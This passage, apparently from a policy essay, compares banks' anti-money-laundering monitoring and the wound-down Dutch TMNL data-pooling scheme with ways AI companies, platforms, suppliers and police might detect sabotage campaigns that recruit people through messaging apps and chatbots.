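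Real monitoring performs badly by comparison. A paper published by Swift, the bank messaging network, puts false positives at roughly 70 to 95% of banks' alerts. Only 2 to 10% of alerts lead to a report to the authorities, and less than a tenth of those reports are of immediate use to the police. So out of 10,000 alerts, fewer than 100 would help an investigation straight away. The BIS estimates that authorities seize $20 billion to $50 billion a year, about 1% of the $2 trillion to $5 trillion laundered, while financial institutions spend $274 billion on compliance.

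### The end of the Dutch scheme

Five Dutch banks tried pooling through a company called Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL), which they agreed to set up in July 2020, according to Ropes & Gray's *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2020). Together the banks handled 9.8 billion payments a year, and the company was meant to find patterns that none of them could see alone, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light*.

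The objections resembled those to monitoring AI users as groups. Privacy-Web's *Dit betekent nieuwe Europese wet voor vooruitstrevende witwasaanpak Nederlandse banken* cites the Dutch data protection authority's warning about "unprecedented mass surveillance" by banks. TMNL replied that it replaced names with codes and, for the time being, monitored only business customers. Privacy-Web still thought the effect on citizens' privacy could be significant.

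In July 2024 the banks announced that they would wind the scheme down because its model was incompatible with a new EU regulation on money laundering (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*). The Dutch financial intelligence unit called the decision premature (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Dutch FIU laments 'premature' wind down of TMNL*).

From July 10, 2027, Article 75 of the regulation will let companies share information in partnerships that supervisors have checked in advance. The EDPB, the EU's data protection board, is helping to write the guidelines. Companies may share information only about higher-risk customers and only where strictly necessary, according to Mondaq's *Central Bank remarks on combatting financial crime*. These limits protect ordinary customers, but they can miss mules with clean records, who may not look risky until someone combines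 the banks' data. A similar rule for AI companies would protect protesters but miss recruits for the same reason.

Sharing information in stages might reduce the conflict. In a conference presentation, Wegner (2025) described banks first exchanging anonymous statistics, then statistics about one customer's network, and only at the end personal data. In the warehouse example, one AI company could begin by asking another how many accounts had mentioned that address during the week. If none had, neither company would need to share a customer's name. Wegner also lists data protection, competition law and bans on warning suspects among the obstacles to joint monitoring by banks, and the first two would apply to AI companies too.

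### Where the comparison with banks fails

Criminals who split a large sum of money usually want to bring it back together. Every transfer has a sender, a recipient and an amount, so moving the money creates a trail between the accounts. The answers that recruits get from a chatbot never have to be combined on a computer. For example, twelve recruits can each use one answer at a railway yard, so that the parts of the plan are combined only there.

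Banks must also verify who their customers are, while a chatbot company may know little more than an email address. Banks also have many confirmed cases to learn from. Hertha's systems did far worse when they had to look for unusual behaviour without examples of known crimes, and AI companies have almost no confirmed examples of a genuine crowd working for one coordinator. The accounts involved in such crimes also make up a much smaller share of the total than the 1% that were illicit in Hertha.

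Payment companies and AI companies both have trouble getting reports to the right country. In 2025, 90% of the unusual transactions that payment companies reported to the Dutch financial intelligence unit had no connection with the Netherlands, according to FIU-the Netherlands' *Annual report 2025* (2026). An American AI company that suspects a plot by a recruit in Lithuania and a handler in Russia would also have to find someone who could act on the information.

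AI companies have one advantage over banks, because a recruit may describe the task to a chatbot. The recruit might ask whether it is legal to install a camera opposite a military base for a man on Telegram, while the bank would see only a €400 payment.

### Detection outside AI companies

Other companies and people have evidence that a provider lacks, and most of it exists whether or not anyone in the campaign uses AI.

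The service where a coordinator finds recruits is probably best placed to detect the scheme. It can see one account making offers to many strangers, a link that is missing when a genuine crowd uses a chatbot. Some of this evidence has been public. Grey Zone advertised Privet Bot to hundreds of thousands of subscribers, and the account was still answering applicants in July 2024, three months after police arrested Dylan Earl. Detecting the account took no complex statistics, but someone had to be willing to remove it or investigate who was behind it. Police can also join such channels. Private encrypted chats are harder for the service to monitor, although it may still see that one account contacts many new people.

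Payments can connect recruits who have never met, as a shared wallet did with three saboteurs. But payment often comes after the job, so payment records are more useful for finding the coordinator's next recruits than for preventing the first attack. Some recruits never get paid, and those who act out of belief or under blackmail may not expect to be. A transfer of a few hundred dollars is also too common to be suspicious on its own.

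Suppliers can help detect a plan that requires something unusual. EU rules give shops and online marketplaces 24 hours to report suspicious purchases of chemicals that can be used to make explosives. These reports do not depend on which chatbot the buyer used, so they also cover people who run open-weight models at home. They would not help against most of the jobs that Russian recruiters hand out, because those require only ordinary purchases such as petrol or spray paint.

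Recruits who come forward can provide the coordinator's messages, the payment offer and perhaps the next task, none of which any company has. Relatives and neighbours can also report suspicions. But recruits who believe a cover story don't know they have anything to report.

A chatbot could warn users who may be unwitting recruits. If a user mentions that a stranger is paying for photographs of a railway bridge, the model could answer the user's question, add that foreign intelligence services recruit people in this way, and give a number to call. The provider would not have to prove that a campaign exists or look at anyone else's account. A mistaken warning would take an innocent photographer a few seconds to read, so a false-positive rate too high for bans might be acceptable for warnings. Committed recruits would ignore the warning, and no published trial seems to have tested how many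 of the others would act on it.

One recruit's phone could also make the providers' records much more useful, because it would give the police the coordinator's exact instructions, the dates and the targets. The police could then ask each company to search for accounts that mentioned these details. The search would start from a known crime instead of from ten million ordinary conversations, which would help investigators see why a question about a night bus might matter.
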